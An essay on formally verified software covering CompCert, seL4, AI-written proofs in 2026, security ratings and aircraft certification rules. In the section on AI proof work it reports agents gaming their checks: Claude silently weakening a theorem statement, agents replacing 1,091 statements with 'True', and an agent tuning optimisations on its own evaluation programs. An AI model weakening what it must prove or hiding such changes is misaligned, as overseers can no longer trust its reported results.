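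### The Csmith experiment

John Regehr's group at the University of Utah spent three years looking for bugs in C compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the group's tool, Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program prints a number that summarises the final values of its variables. The researchers compile the program with several compilers, run the compiled versions and compare the numbers. If one compiler's version prints a different number from the rest, that compiler probably has a bug.

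The comparison is fair only if the program has a single correct meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. Csmith has to avoid or neutralise all of them, so it analyses each piece of code during generation, discards unsafe pieces, and adds checks around arithmetic that might overflow.

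The group reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of those 79 the highest priority. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. Several of them were routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems. A version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out larger.

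CompCert also had six bugs that caused it to produce wrong code silently, all in the unverified front end. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's automatic conversions between integer types. Two more bugs came from the mathematical model of the PowerPC, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler caught the oversized numbers. There were also a handful of crashes.

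But Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code bugs at all, after about six CPU-years of testing. This is strong evidence for the proof, since Csmith targets optimisation passes. But Csmith's programs did not use floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory, so the test did not cover those features.

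The experiment also supports testing. The group ran a million random programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM. LLVM 1.9 miscompiled about 2,060 of them, and LLVM 2.8 miscompiled only two, after its developers had fixed dozens of bugs that Csmith found. GCC 4.5 still miscompiled 54. These counts leave out bugs that Csmith cannot trigger, but a few academics with a testing tool greatly improved compilers that millions of people already used, possibly with no more labour than CompCert took. A funder choosing between the two projects in 2005 could reasonably have picked the testing tool.

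### Why GCC and LLVM kept their users

For most programmers, CompCert is a slower compiler than GCC or LLVM, and it accepts fewer programs. It compiles most of C but not C++, while GCC and LLVM handle both. Wang and colleagues searched the standard SPEC CPU2026 benchmarks for programs written entirely in C and within CompCert's subset, and found only six.

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on servers that mostly run its own compiled C code, and CompCert makes that code take 26% longer. Switching would cost about $2.6 million a year in extra machines, before any licence fee. The switch would be worthwhile only if compiler bugs cost the company more than that each year.

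Compiler bugs rarely cause serious trouble for software companies, because a company tests the compiled program, and those tests can catch the compiler's mistakes along with its own. Leroy himself considers the impact of compiler bugs low for software that relies on testing alone. When a bug does turn up, there is usually an easy workaround. Yang and colleagues quote a compiler specialist who says that software companies turn off the optimiser for one or two files.

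GCC and LLVM also benefit from their licensing. Both are free and open source, so a chip maker that wants C programs to run well on its processors can improve both compilers directly and reach nearly every C programmer. CompCert has far fewer users, and companies have to pay to use it.

Some of the harm from compiler bugs falls on people who had no say in the choice of compiler. Commercial compiler vendors gave Yang and colleagues a cool reception, since they were a potential source of bad publicity rather than paying customers. *Toward understanding compiler bugs in GCC and LLVM* (Sun, Zhang and Su, 2016) examined about 50,000 bugs that had accumulated over more than a decade, and neither compiler lost its dominance because of them. But in the server example, even a company that bore every loss itself would probably stay with GCC. Speed and features seem to explain more of CompCert's small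 market share than harm to people who didn't choose the compiler does.

### Where CompCert is the faster choice

Leroy reports that some makers of safety-critical software turn off every compiler optimisation and have people review the assembly code by hand, which lengthens development and makes the program slow. In his tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran more than twice as fast as those compiled with GCC without optimisation. CompCert could therefore speed up an aircraft's software, even though it would slow down a web company's.

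The argument for using CompCert in such work is that its proof can replace some of that review. If the compiler cannot introduce errors, a manufacturer can concentrate on checking its source code and turn on the optimisations. Part of the saving depends on certification credit, which means a regulator accepting a proof in place of tests or reviews it would otherwise require. The PowerPC bugs showed that reviewers would still have to check the assembler, the linker and the description of the processor.

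Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert let Airbus improve the worst-case execution time of some of its software by 12%. Worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take, which matters for a flight-control calculation that has to finish on schedule. The benefit is better performance at a given level of assurance, which a manager can measure directly, unlike an avoided failure.

### AI takes over the proof work

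In 2026 AI agents began doing this kind of proof work in weeks. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to prove the correctness of a pass of CertiCoq, another verified compiler. Claude produced about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, using a template proof that had taken human experts several months. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude wrote a new compiler and its proofs in 34 days under Rinard's supervision.

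Wang and colleagues went further and had OpenAI's models move CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean. One expert directed the work for about six weeks, and only three of their 1,071 messages gave technical direction. The agents used 83.5 billion recorded tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Most were repeated input, which is cheap. At invented prices of $5 per million new input tokens, $0.50 per million repeated ones and $30 per million output tokens, the bill would be about $74,000. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that Claude agents wrote an unverified C compiler for about $20,000.

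*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) is a better test of new work than the port, which had a finished proof to copy. Ebner guided Claude for four weeks as it wrote a small JavaScript engine, which compiles programs while they run, and a proof that the engine never crashes. The proof is 485,000 lines long for about 6,500 lines of C, a ratio that Ebner says would be prohibitive for people. At the same invented prices, it would have cost about $7,500. Ebner did not prove that the engine computes the right answers, which is what CompCert's theorem covers.

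The agents' worst failure was changing what they had to prove. Claude silently weakened one of Paraskevopoulou's theorem statements when it got stuck. In the CompCert port, a first audit found that agents had replaced 1,091 statements with "True", which is trivial to prove. Checking and repairing the translated definitions and statements used about 59% of that project's tokens. Errors also persisted in the trusted base. Ebner's first proofs relied on an unrealistic model of the machine, which hid two real bugs until he asked a different AI model to criticise his assumptions.

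Full proof also still takes more work than the shortcut Leroy used for registers, where a verified checker inspects each result. In Rinard's project, the agent delivered optimisations with such checks much sooner than it delivered proofs. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) reports that fully verified optimisations needed several further sessions of proof work after the code was finished.

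Proofs that need little human work could remove much of CompCert's speed disadvantage. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the Lean version, and it added three new verified optimisations without human help. These closed more than half of the speed gap with GCC on the 29 small programs, but only about a sixth on the larger ones. The agent had also tuned its changes on the same programs that the researchers used to measure them. C++ would be harder to add, because somebody would first have to define precisely what every C++ program means.

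## seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof

An operating system's kernel runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can expose every program on the machine. seL4 is a small kernel. In July 2009, researchers at NICTA, an institute funded by the Australian government, finished proving that its C code meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. In a well-known later test, professional attackers failed to take over a drone and a helicopter running seL4. Even so, the proof's maintainers have struggled to find funding for its upkeep.

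### A kernel small enough to prove

Most operating systems put device drivers, file systems and network software inside the kernel. A microkernel such as seL4 leaves them outside, where they run as ordinary programs and can do less damage. seL4 schedules threads (the strands of work within programs), gives each program its own memory, passes messages between programs and delivers signals from the hardware. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*).

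A program can use an object the kernel manages only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to the object with certain rights over it. On a drone, for example, the camera program might hold a capability to send messages to the radio program but none for the flight controller's memory. It then couldn't change that memory, whatever its code did.

### Functional correctness

Klein's team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, defines what each call to the kernel does but not how. For instance, it lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run. The executable specification, 13,000 lines, adds the data structures and algorithms. The team generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The third level is the C code, which they wrote by hand to make the kernel fast.

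A lower level refines a higher one if everything the lower one can do is something the higher one allows. To prove this, the team used a step-by-step match like Leroy's for CompCert. With a relation R that links each state σ of the higher level to the matching states s of the lower one, they showed for every possible step that

R(σ, s) and s → s′ ⟹ there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

where the arrow → means "can move in one step to". Klein's team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. They allowed user programs to do anything at all, which means that the result covers malicious programs too.

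The kernel therefore never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a null pointer, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

Most of the work went into invariants, facts about the kernel's data that have to stay true whatever the kernel does. The team proved more than 150 of them, and they took 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must make sure that nothing still refers to an old object there. Searching the whole system for references would be slow, so the kernel keeps a tree of capabilities and checks only whether the block's own capability has any children. To justify this check, the team proved that every object in use has a capability pointing to it, and that any capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's capability. So if the block's capability has no children,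 nothing in the block is in use. Every operation in the kernel has to preserve these facts, including operations that have little to do with memory.

Before serious work on the C proof began, student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had found 16 defects in the code. The proof found another 144. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification, though many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The comparison overstates the advantage of proof a little, since more users would have found some of those bugs without it.

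### Integrity and confidentiality

Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their result shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. A specification could, for example, allow one program to overwrite another's data. The team addressed this with two further proofs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes these proofs and their costs.

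Integrity means that a program can change only the data that the system's access policy allows. Because the C code refines the abstract specification, the team could prove integrity for the specification and have it hold for the code without extra work. The proof took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimated was about a tenth of the effort of proving integrity directly for the C code.

Confidentiality, which means that a program can't learn anything about another without permission, was harder to prove because refinement doesn't automatically preserve it. Suppose the specification lets the scheduler run either of two threads. Code could choose between them based on a third program's secret and still obey the specification, but an observer could work out the secret from the choice. The team had to remove such freedom from the specification and then repair the earlier proofs, which took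 18.5 person-months. Changes to the scheduler and the confidentiality proof brought the total to 40.7 person-months.

### What the proofs assume

In 2009 the team assumed that the C compiler worked. They later removed that assumption for one family of ARM processors by checking the compiled kernel against the C code, with the help of automated solvers. The assumptions that remained in 2014 were:

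- The hardware behaves as the model says.
- The handwritten assembly code is correct.
- The code that starts the kernel, about 1,200 lines in 2009, is correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches properly.
- For confidentiality, whoever builds the system has configured it in the restricted way that the proof requires, and attackers don't use timing.

seL4's proof does not cover leaks through timing. When a program reads memory, it changes what is in the processor's cache, and another program can detect this by measuring how long its own reads take. Slides by Sison (2026), *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, show that in June 2026 researchers were still clearing obstacles to a proof against such leaks.

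Bugs also turn up in the parts that nobody has proved. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, fixed problems in unverified configurations after an audit of code outside the proofs. Anthropic had reported a number of the problems, and some of the changes affected security. CompCert's wrong-code bugs were also outside its proof. A buyer who runs an unverified configuration of seL4 because it supports the right processor gets a carefully written kernel without a proof that covers it.

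### What it cost per line

According to the 2009 paper, the proof took 20 person-years, with nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 on the proof of seL4 itself. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. The team expected that proving a similar kernel with the same methods would take six person-years, or eight including developing the kernel.

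In 2014 they gave the total cost of the kernel and its correctness proof as $362 per line of C. That implies a rate of

$362 × 8,700 lines ÷ 22.7 person-years ≈ $139,000 per person-year

and the cost then divides as follows.

| Work | Person-years | Cost per line of C |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 | $35 |
| Reusable tools and libraries | 9 | $144 |
| Specifications and proof for seL4 | 11.5 | $183 |
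| Total | 22.7 | $362 |
| The team's estimate for a new kernel and its proof | 8 | $127 |

The security proofs came later and added $78 per line by the team's own reckoning.

The 2009 paper compared seL4's cost with that of conventional high-assurance development, using an industry rule of thumb for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for rating the security of products. The rule is $1,000 per line, which would put a kernel of seL4's size at $8.7 million, nearly three times seL4's cost of about $3.1 million. The paper gave the rule as $10,000 per line, which would imply a cost of $87 million and a nearly thirtyfold saving. Klein and colleagues corrected the figure in 2014, calling it an "embarrassing typo". Even the threefold saving may be overstated, because the price of certification presumably covers outside evaluators and paperwork, and seL4's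 figure doesn't.

Proof looks more laborious when compared with ordinary software development. A standard formula based on code size predicts that a kernel like this would take four person-years without any special assurance, and the team concluded that a verified one would take only twice as much work, or eight person-years. However, they had written this kernel in 2.2 person-years. The eight-person-year estimate is nearly four times that, and the 22.7 person-years they actually spent is about ten times.

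Kernels may also take an unusual amount of work to verify. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) compare seL4 with CompCert, a verified compiler that took far less work. They point out that a kernel's specification is much longer than a compiler's and that its parts depend on one another, which makes the proof harder to divide.

The verified kernel was still fast. Passing a message, the most important operation in a microkernel, took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 in a rival kernel with handwritten assembly code. A 10% penalty on one operation is much easier to accept than CompCert's penalty on every program.

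### The HACMS attacks

DARPA used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to test whether verified software would stop skilled attackers. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the programme, write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to the decision to fund it. One team rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots or fly itself. Another worked on a small robot and an autonomous heavy transport truck, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

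DARPA hired professional attackers, known as the Red Team, and gave them six weeks at a time with the source code and design documents. The programme was about remote attacks, so the tests of the rebuilt vehicles excluded attacks that needed physical access. Fisher and colleagues report the results for the aircraft, as do Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

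| Test | What the attackers had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | Source code and documents | Took control of the quadcopter in flight; could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere |
| Quadcopter after the first rebuild | The same | Could not break in |
| Both aircraft after the second rebuild, with seL4 | The same, plus administrator access to the Linux software on board | Could not get out of the Linux partition or disturb the flight |
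| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick | Compromised some subsystems but not the safety of the flight |

The engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer in stages. They first moved the existing software, including Linux, into a virtual machine running on seL4. Next they split it into several virtual machines with limited communication between them, then replaced the most critical ones with small purpose-built programs. They left the camera software on Linux and expected attackers to break into it. Boeing engineers with no training in formal methods did most of this work. This matters for a method that needs experts, because a few specialists can prove one component and many ordinary engineers can build on it.

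Much of the software on the aircraft had no proof. The Linux partition was a stock system, and the network code was ordinary C. The team wrote the communication, encryption and mission-management programs in Ivory, a language from Galois that rules out memory errors and crashes but does not guarantee that a program does the right thing. The team argued only informally that these parts together kept the aircraft secure. They also assumed that the hardware was correct and that nobody could break the encryption, and they did not try to defend against radio jamming.

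HACMS is good evidence that the whole approach works, but weaker evidence for proof in particular, because the rebuild changed several things at once. The original quadcopter had almost no security, while the new one rejected any message without valid credentials. The Red Team had already failed once to break into the new one before seL4 was installed. Nobody tested the same design on a well-made unverified microkernel, which might also have withstood six weeks of attacks. The test with administrator access is the most informative about seL4, since the attackers were already inside and only the kernel's isolation kept them from the flight controls.

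With ten years' hindsight, DARPA chose HACMS as its most influential programme, and the British research agency ARIA has cited it as a precedent for its own work on AI.

### Who paid after the proof

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, joined CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, when it absorbed NICTA in 2015. In April 2020 the group's leaders set up the seL4 Foundation to attract more contributors and users. Its founding members were CSIRO, the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and four companies, according to CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation*. A year later Andronick (2021) announced that she, Gerwin Klein and Rafal Kolanski were leaving CSIRO to start a verification company, which became Proofcraft.

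CSIRO ended its support for the group in May 2021. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* quoted a spokesperson who called formal methods "a mature area of technology" and said they were well supported elsewhere. InnovationAus reported that the agency was cutting 70 positions in its digital arm and planned to create new ones under a strategy built around AI. Gernot Heiser, the group's founder, replied on his blog, microkerneldude (2021), that the claim of maturity was "stunning on so many levels" and that seL4 was only the starting point of the group's research.

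This is a very direct case of a funder moving money from proof to AI, but CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, also had a commercial reason. He said that the group's technology had gone into two billion mobile devices and that the agency received no continuing royalties, according to InnovationAus' *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*. The kernel in those devices was a predecessor of seL4, sold by the group's first spin-out company. General Dynamics bought that company in 2012, and seL4 itself became open source in 2014. Marshall's complaint was about who collected the returns. The charge of structural underfunding depends on whether the work was worth its cost to society as a whole, which his complaint doesn't address.

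CSIRO was partly right about outside support. The Foundation and Proofcraft already existed, but neither could take over the whole group at once. UNSW provided six months of funding to keep most of the team together, more than a dozen people from CSIRO and a similar number at the university. Since then the proofs have depended on various funders, named in announcements by the seL4 Foundation, Trustworthy Systems (2022) and Proofcraft (2026).

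| Who paid | What for |
|---|---|
| Australian Research Council | Confidentiality on RISC-V processors |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Research at UNSW, and Proofcraft's proofs for 64-bit Arm processors |
| seL4 Foundation and its member XCalibyte | Early parts of the code proof for the real-time version |
| DARPA | Moving the proof of the real-time version to 64-bit Arm |
| Germany's Cyberagentur | Proofs for a version that runs a separate kernel on each processor core |

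Most of this money comes from governments, and much of it from agencies with security needs of their own. The clearest example is the NCSC, which began studying seL4 in 2016, joined the Foundation in February 2022 and announced funding that June for proofs on a new processor. Its researchers had studied the kernel for about six years by then.

### Why upkeep is expensive

The 2009 paper gives some idea of how much work it takes to repair the proof when developers change the kernel. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. Adding interrupts and a full memory system took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to prove.

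The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much work it takes to repair the proof. The team added reply capabilities, which the kernel creates when a message arrives so that the receiver can answer once. The change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions about when capabilities could appear and disappear. Repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort. On the other hand, verified code doesn't need the bug fixes that take up so much of ordinary maintenance.

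New processors add to the work. After the NCSC announced its support in June 2022, Proofcraft finished functional correctness on AArch64, the 64-bit version of the Arm design, in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. That is just over four years for guarantees that seL4 had on older Arm processors by the end of 2012. On RISC-V, an open processor design, integrity and confidentiality came only five months apart, in July and December 2021 (Trustworthy Systems, 2021). We don't know how many people worked on each, so the difference doesn't show that AArch64 is the harder design.

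The real-time version, called MCS for "mixed-criticality systems", was a larger job. In these systems, important and unimportant programs share a processor. In a car, the brakes must get their processor time even if the music player malfunctions. MCS changed much of the kernel, and Proofcraft finished proving its functional correctness in June 2026, on RISC-V only. Until then, a carmaker who wanted this feature had to use a version of the kernel without that proof.

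The money for MCS came in pieces. The Foundation paid Proofcraft to start the proof linking the design to the C code. XCalibyte then donated enough to set up the framework of theorems for the kernel's roughly 500 C functions, and the Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* asked for more funding. Such proofs are hard to fund because everyone who uses an open-source kernel benefits from them, whoever pays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extending the proof costs $1 million and that ten companies would each gain $300,000 from it. Together they would gain $3 million, so the proof easily passes the break-even test for the group, but no single company would buy it. Each would do better to wait for another to pay. Research grants don't reliably fill the gap, because they usually go to new results, and a fourth or fifth version of an old theorem may not seem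 new.

Better engineering can lower the cost. In a talk listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), Klein reported that the share of supported Arm platforms with a verified kernel had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. A platform here is a particular chip or board, and adding one is a much smaller change than adding a new processor design. For one new platform, the proofs held without any work by proof engineers. AI-written proofs might spare proof engineers the work on larger changes too.

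Regulation could bring in more paying users. The organisers of a panel at the 2026 seL4 summit described a deadlock in which companies won't invest in the technology without a market, the market won't grow until authorities require proof, and authorities won't require it until the technology matures. Andronick explains in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that she has been trying to change one set of rules, the draft European security standard for operating systems. The draft originally did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would have earned no credit for the proof and would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors. The drafters have since accepted her three proposals, which add proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as ways to meet the standard, but the text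 is not yet final.

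## Security ratings and aircraft rules that asked for proof

The people asking European standards bodies to recognise seL4's proofs are counting on official rules to bring in paying users. American defence officials tried something similar in the 1980s, when they reserved their top computer-security rating, A1, for systems with a mathematically verified design. Only four evaluations ended in that rating, and Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the world's largest computer makers, cancelled its A1 product in 1990 for lack of buyers. Aviation authorities had more success with a more modest offer, which lets aircraft makers substitute proofs for some required tests. Airbus has done so on several aircraft.

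### The Orange Book

In the 1960s computers began serving several people at once, so a secret file and a user with no clearance could share a machine. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe how teams of testers defeated the security of every system they attacked. In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it had no safe way to share computers.

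In 1983 the Department of Defense published criteria for rating the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) explains that officials had until then mostly paid contractors to build secure systems. They now wanted commercial vendors to add security to their own products and expected customers to pay for it.

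The central rules concern labels such as "secret". If L(s) is the clearance of a program s and L(o) is the classification of a file o, then

s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o)

s may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o)

The first rule stops a program from reading above its clearance. The second stops a program with secret clearance from copying secrets into an unclassified file, even if an enemy has tampered with the program.

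Programs can get around both rules. Suppose the computer refuses changes to a file while any program is reading it. A top-secret program can open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. An uncleared program receives the message by repeatedly trying to change the file. If the programs exchanged ten signals a second, a message of 1,000 characters would take about 13 minutes. Specialists call this a covert channel, and designers found they could slow such channels but not remove them all.

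| Rating | Main addition at this level | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control who can open their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels, with the two rules above | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, with proof that it fits the model | 4 |

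The counts, which come from Lipner, include repeat evaluations of new versions and a few databases and network components.

Even at A1, the proof covered the design but not the code. Drafts of the Orange Book included a higher rating, A2, for proofs that reached the source code, but officials dropped it. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate from the period that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and that there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. DEC's kernel eventually had almost 50,000 statements. At that rate, verifying its code would have taken 38 to 114 person-years, assuming 220 working days a year.

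Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built automated theorem provers, called the official standard for design proofs a "travesty of mathematical proof" because the people writing the code might never speak to the people writing the specification. Peter Neumann, of the research institute SRI, thought design proofs were perfectly sensible. He believed that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that finding design flaws brought the quickest benefit.

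### DEC's cancelled kernel

DEC conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. The kernel divided one machine into several virtual machines, each of which could run an ordinary operating system at its own security level. DEC's engineers had a prototype running by 1984, but full trials at customers' sites began only in late 1989. DEC cancelled the kernel even though the trials went well and the engineers were confident that it could earn an A1 rating.

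Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, who later wrote the history of the Orange Book, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that there were too few buyers and that "canceling the project was a better business decision than shipping the product". Some of his colleagues thought there were enough. But the VAX model that the kernel ran on had become slow and expensive compared with newer ones. Potential customers complained about the lack of Ethernet support, which the team had left out to save time. Many customers had also moved from shared computers to individual workstations, where keeping users apart mattered less. American export controls on systems rated B3 or A1 would probably have blocked many sales, even to NATO allies. DEC had plans to fix the technical problems but did not believe the market would repay the cost.

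Proof probably didn't cause most of this delay. The kernel was already running at customers' sites while the formal specification, which would have been more than 12,000 lines long, was still incomplete. The engineers admitted that they never connected the formal work well with the programming.

Honeywell finished the first A1 system, a communications processor called SCOMP, in 1985. The company sold fewer than 30 of them and never broke even on the product. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over a B3 rating, so Honeywell gave up further formal work on it.

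Government buyers were a large part of the problem. Their requests for proposals implied strict security requirements, which officials then waived or weakened because a highly rated system was expensive and was outdated by the time evaluators finished with it. Low sales raised the price of each unit, which drove away more buyers. According to *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a National Security Agency project, even the national security community could not resist the features and savings of ordinary commercial products, despite repeated warnings about security.

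These buyers had a lot to lose from a leak, so their reluctance is some evidence that A1 systems were not worth their price. It isn't conclusive, because the official buying a computer had to pay for security from one project's budget, while a leak would have harmed the whole government.

An easier requirement worked much better. In 1987 the government told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most vendors could bring their standard products up to C2, so the agencies gave up very little by complying. Even so, Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, since it diverted researchers and vendors to features and paperwork that customers didn't value.

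### What an A1 proof cost

*Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) gives unusually detailed figures for LOCK, a system that the government's computer security centre commissioned from Honeywell in 1987. The developers spent 64,448 hours designing, writing and testing the security-critical software. The formal work added 37,581 hours, or 58%. At 1,800 hours a year, that is about 21 person-years, roughly what seL4's proof took. LOCK had 13 times as much security-critical code as seL4, but its proof covered only the design.

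The formal work uncovered 68% of the security flaws that the team detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms. This is a strong result, though the team could not say how many flaws went undetected. When the developers turned LOCK into a product, a guard for military email, only 14% of the flaws they found were of a type that formal work could detect. The mathematical model described who could see which data, but left out other things customers needed, such as performance and availability.

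LOCK cost about $23 million and never received its A1 rating. By then its developers were a small, struggling company that could not risk the cost of an evaluation that might require extensive revisions, so they gave their proofs and documents directly to customers instead. On 1 January 2000, the government withdrew the Department of Defense's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), the set of standards that included the Orange Book.

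### Proofs that nobody reads

While the Orange Book was being drafted, some computer scientists were disputing whether proofs about programs deserved any trust. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the best-known attack in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They pointed out that mathematicians publish many faulty proofs. Theorems become trustworthy because other mathematicians read the proofs, explain them to one another, simplify them and use the results in their own work, and so discover mistakes. Nobody would do this for proofs about programs, they argued, because those proofs are long and boring. They also thought that a real program's specification would be about as complicated as the program itself, and that both would keep changing.

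Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of the field they were attacking, called the article "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Developers of proof assistants gave a better answer by pointing out that a computer can check every step of a boring proof. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Robert Pollack argued that people need to examine only the checking program, which can be small, and the statement of the theorem. Every proof made with a checker depends on that checker, so many people have a reason to examine it.

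Experience since then has supported Pollack on proofs and the three critics on specifications. The faults that testers and auditors found around CompCert and seL4 were in unverified code or in the models of the hardware, not in the checked proofs. But somebody still has to read the specification carefully, and it can be almost as long as the critics feared. The seL4 specification is more than half as long as the C code it covers.

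The philosopher James Fetzer objected in 1988 that a proof is about a mathematical model and can never guarantee what a physical machine will do. Ten verification researchers replied that the journal had been irresponsible to publish him and that he had misrepresented their aims. By then, a British company was already using a proof as a selling point for its microprocessor, VIPER.

Scientists at the Ministry of Defence had designed the VIPER chip for safety-critical equipment. The sales literature advertised a mathematical proof that the chip matched its specification. Avra Cohn, a Cambridge researcher, had completed a machine-checked proof for the upper levels of the design, but nobody had finished one that reached the circuits, where the designers relied partly on systematic simulation. Cohn warned in print against reading too much into the word "verified". Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt,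 who reviewed the work for NASA, concluded that the formal proof was incomplete. In 1991 Charter Technologies sued the ministry, alleging that it had misrepresented the chip, but the company went into liquidation before a court could decide what counts as a proof.

Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who co-wrote the history of the Orange Book, had predicted with colleagues in 1987 that such a case would arise. His book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) describes how mathematicians and computer scientists have disagreed about whether a proof is an argument that convinces a competent reader or a chain of formal steps that a machine can check. This disagreement gives buyers a reason to settle in advance what the seller must prove and how, though MacKenzie doesn't treat it as grounds for dismissing verification.

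MacKenzie also discusses a question from Tony Hoare, who had invented one of the main methods of proving programs correct. In 1996 Hoare asked how software had become so reliable without proof. He answered that good management, thorough testing and cautious design had worked much better than he and his colleagues had expected. His answer supports the view that cheaper methods had reduced the need for proof.

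### The rules for aircraft software

Airlines cannot fly passengers in a new airliner until authorities such as the American FAA have certified it. Its makers normally show that its software is acceptable by following a standard called DO-178, which industry and regulators write together. Version B dates from 1992 and version C from the end of 2011. The standard requires more work on software whose failure could do more harm.

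| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on every decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major, with discomfort or possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
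| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage of the code's structure |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

At level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take the decision "A and (B or C)". Testing every combination would take eight tests, but four are enough:

| A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | false |
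| true | false | true | true |

The first and second rows differ only in A, the first and third only in B, and the last two only in C. A large program contains thousands of decisions, and engineers have to derive the tests from the requirements, not just from the code.

Verifying aircraft software is expensive. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. It also reports that since DO-178B appeared, nobody had attributed a fatality to software that implemented its requirements wrongly. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are consistent with this, because the flight-control software did what Boeing had specified and the specification was dangerous. So proving that aircraft code meets its requirements could prevent few additional deaths, and its main attraction is that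 it could cost less than the existing process.

### How a proof earns certification credit

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out when a proof can replace a test. Suppose, as an invented example, that a function must limit a command x, in degrees, to the range from −25 to 25. An engineer could write its requirements as a contract:

For any x from −90 to 90, the result is x, except that values above 25 become 25 and values below −25 become −25.

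A tester would try values around the limits and then measure how much of the code the tests had run. That measurement makes no sense for a proof, which doesn't run the code. Moy and Ledinot describe what engineers must do instead:

- They prove every requirement and justify every assumption, such as the range of x.
- They check that the requirements give an output for every permitted input. Here the three cases leave no gap and don't overlap.
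- They check that the result depends only on the data that the design says it should, which here means x.
- They review the code for anything that serves no requirement, including code that can never run.

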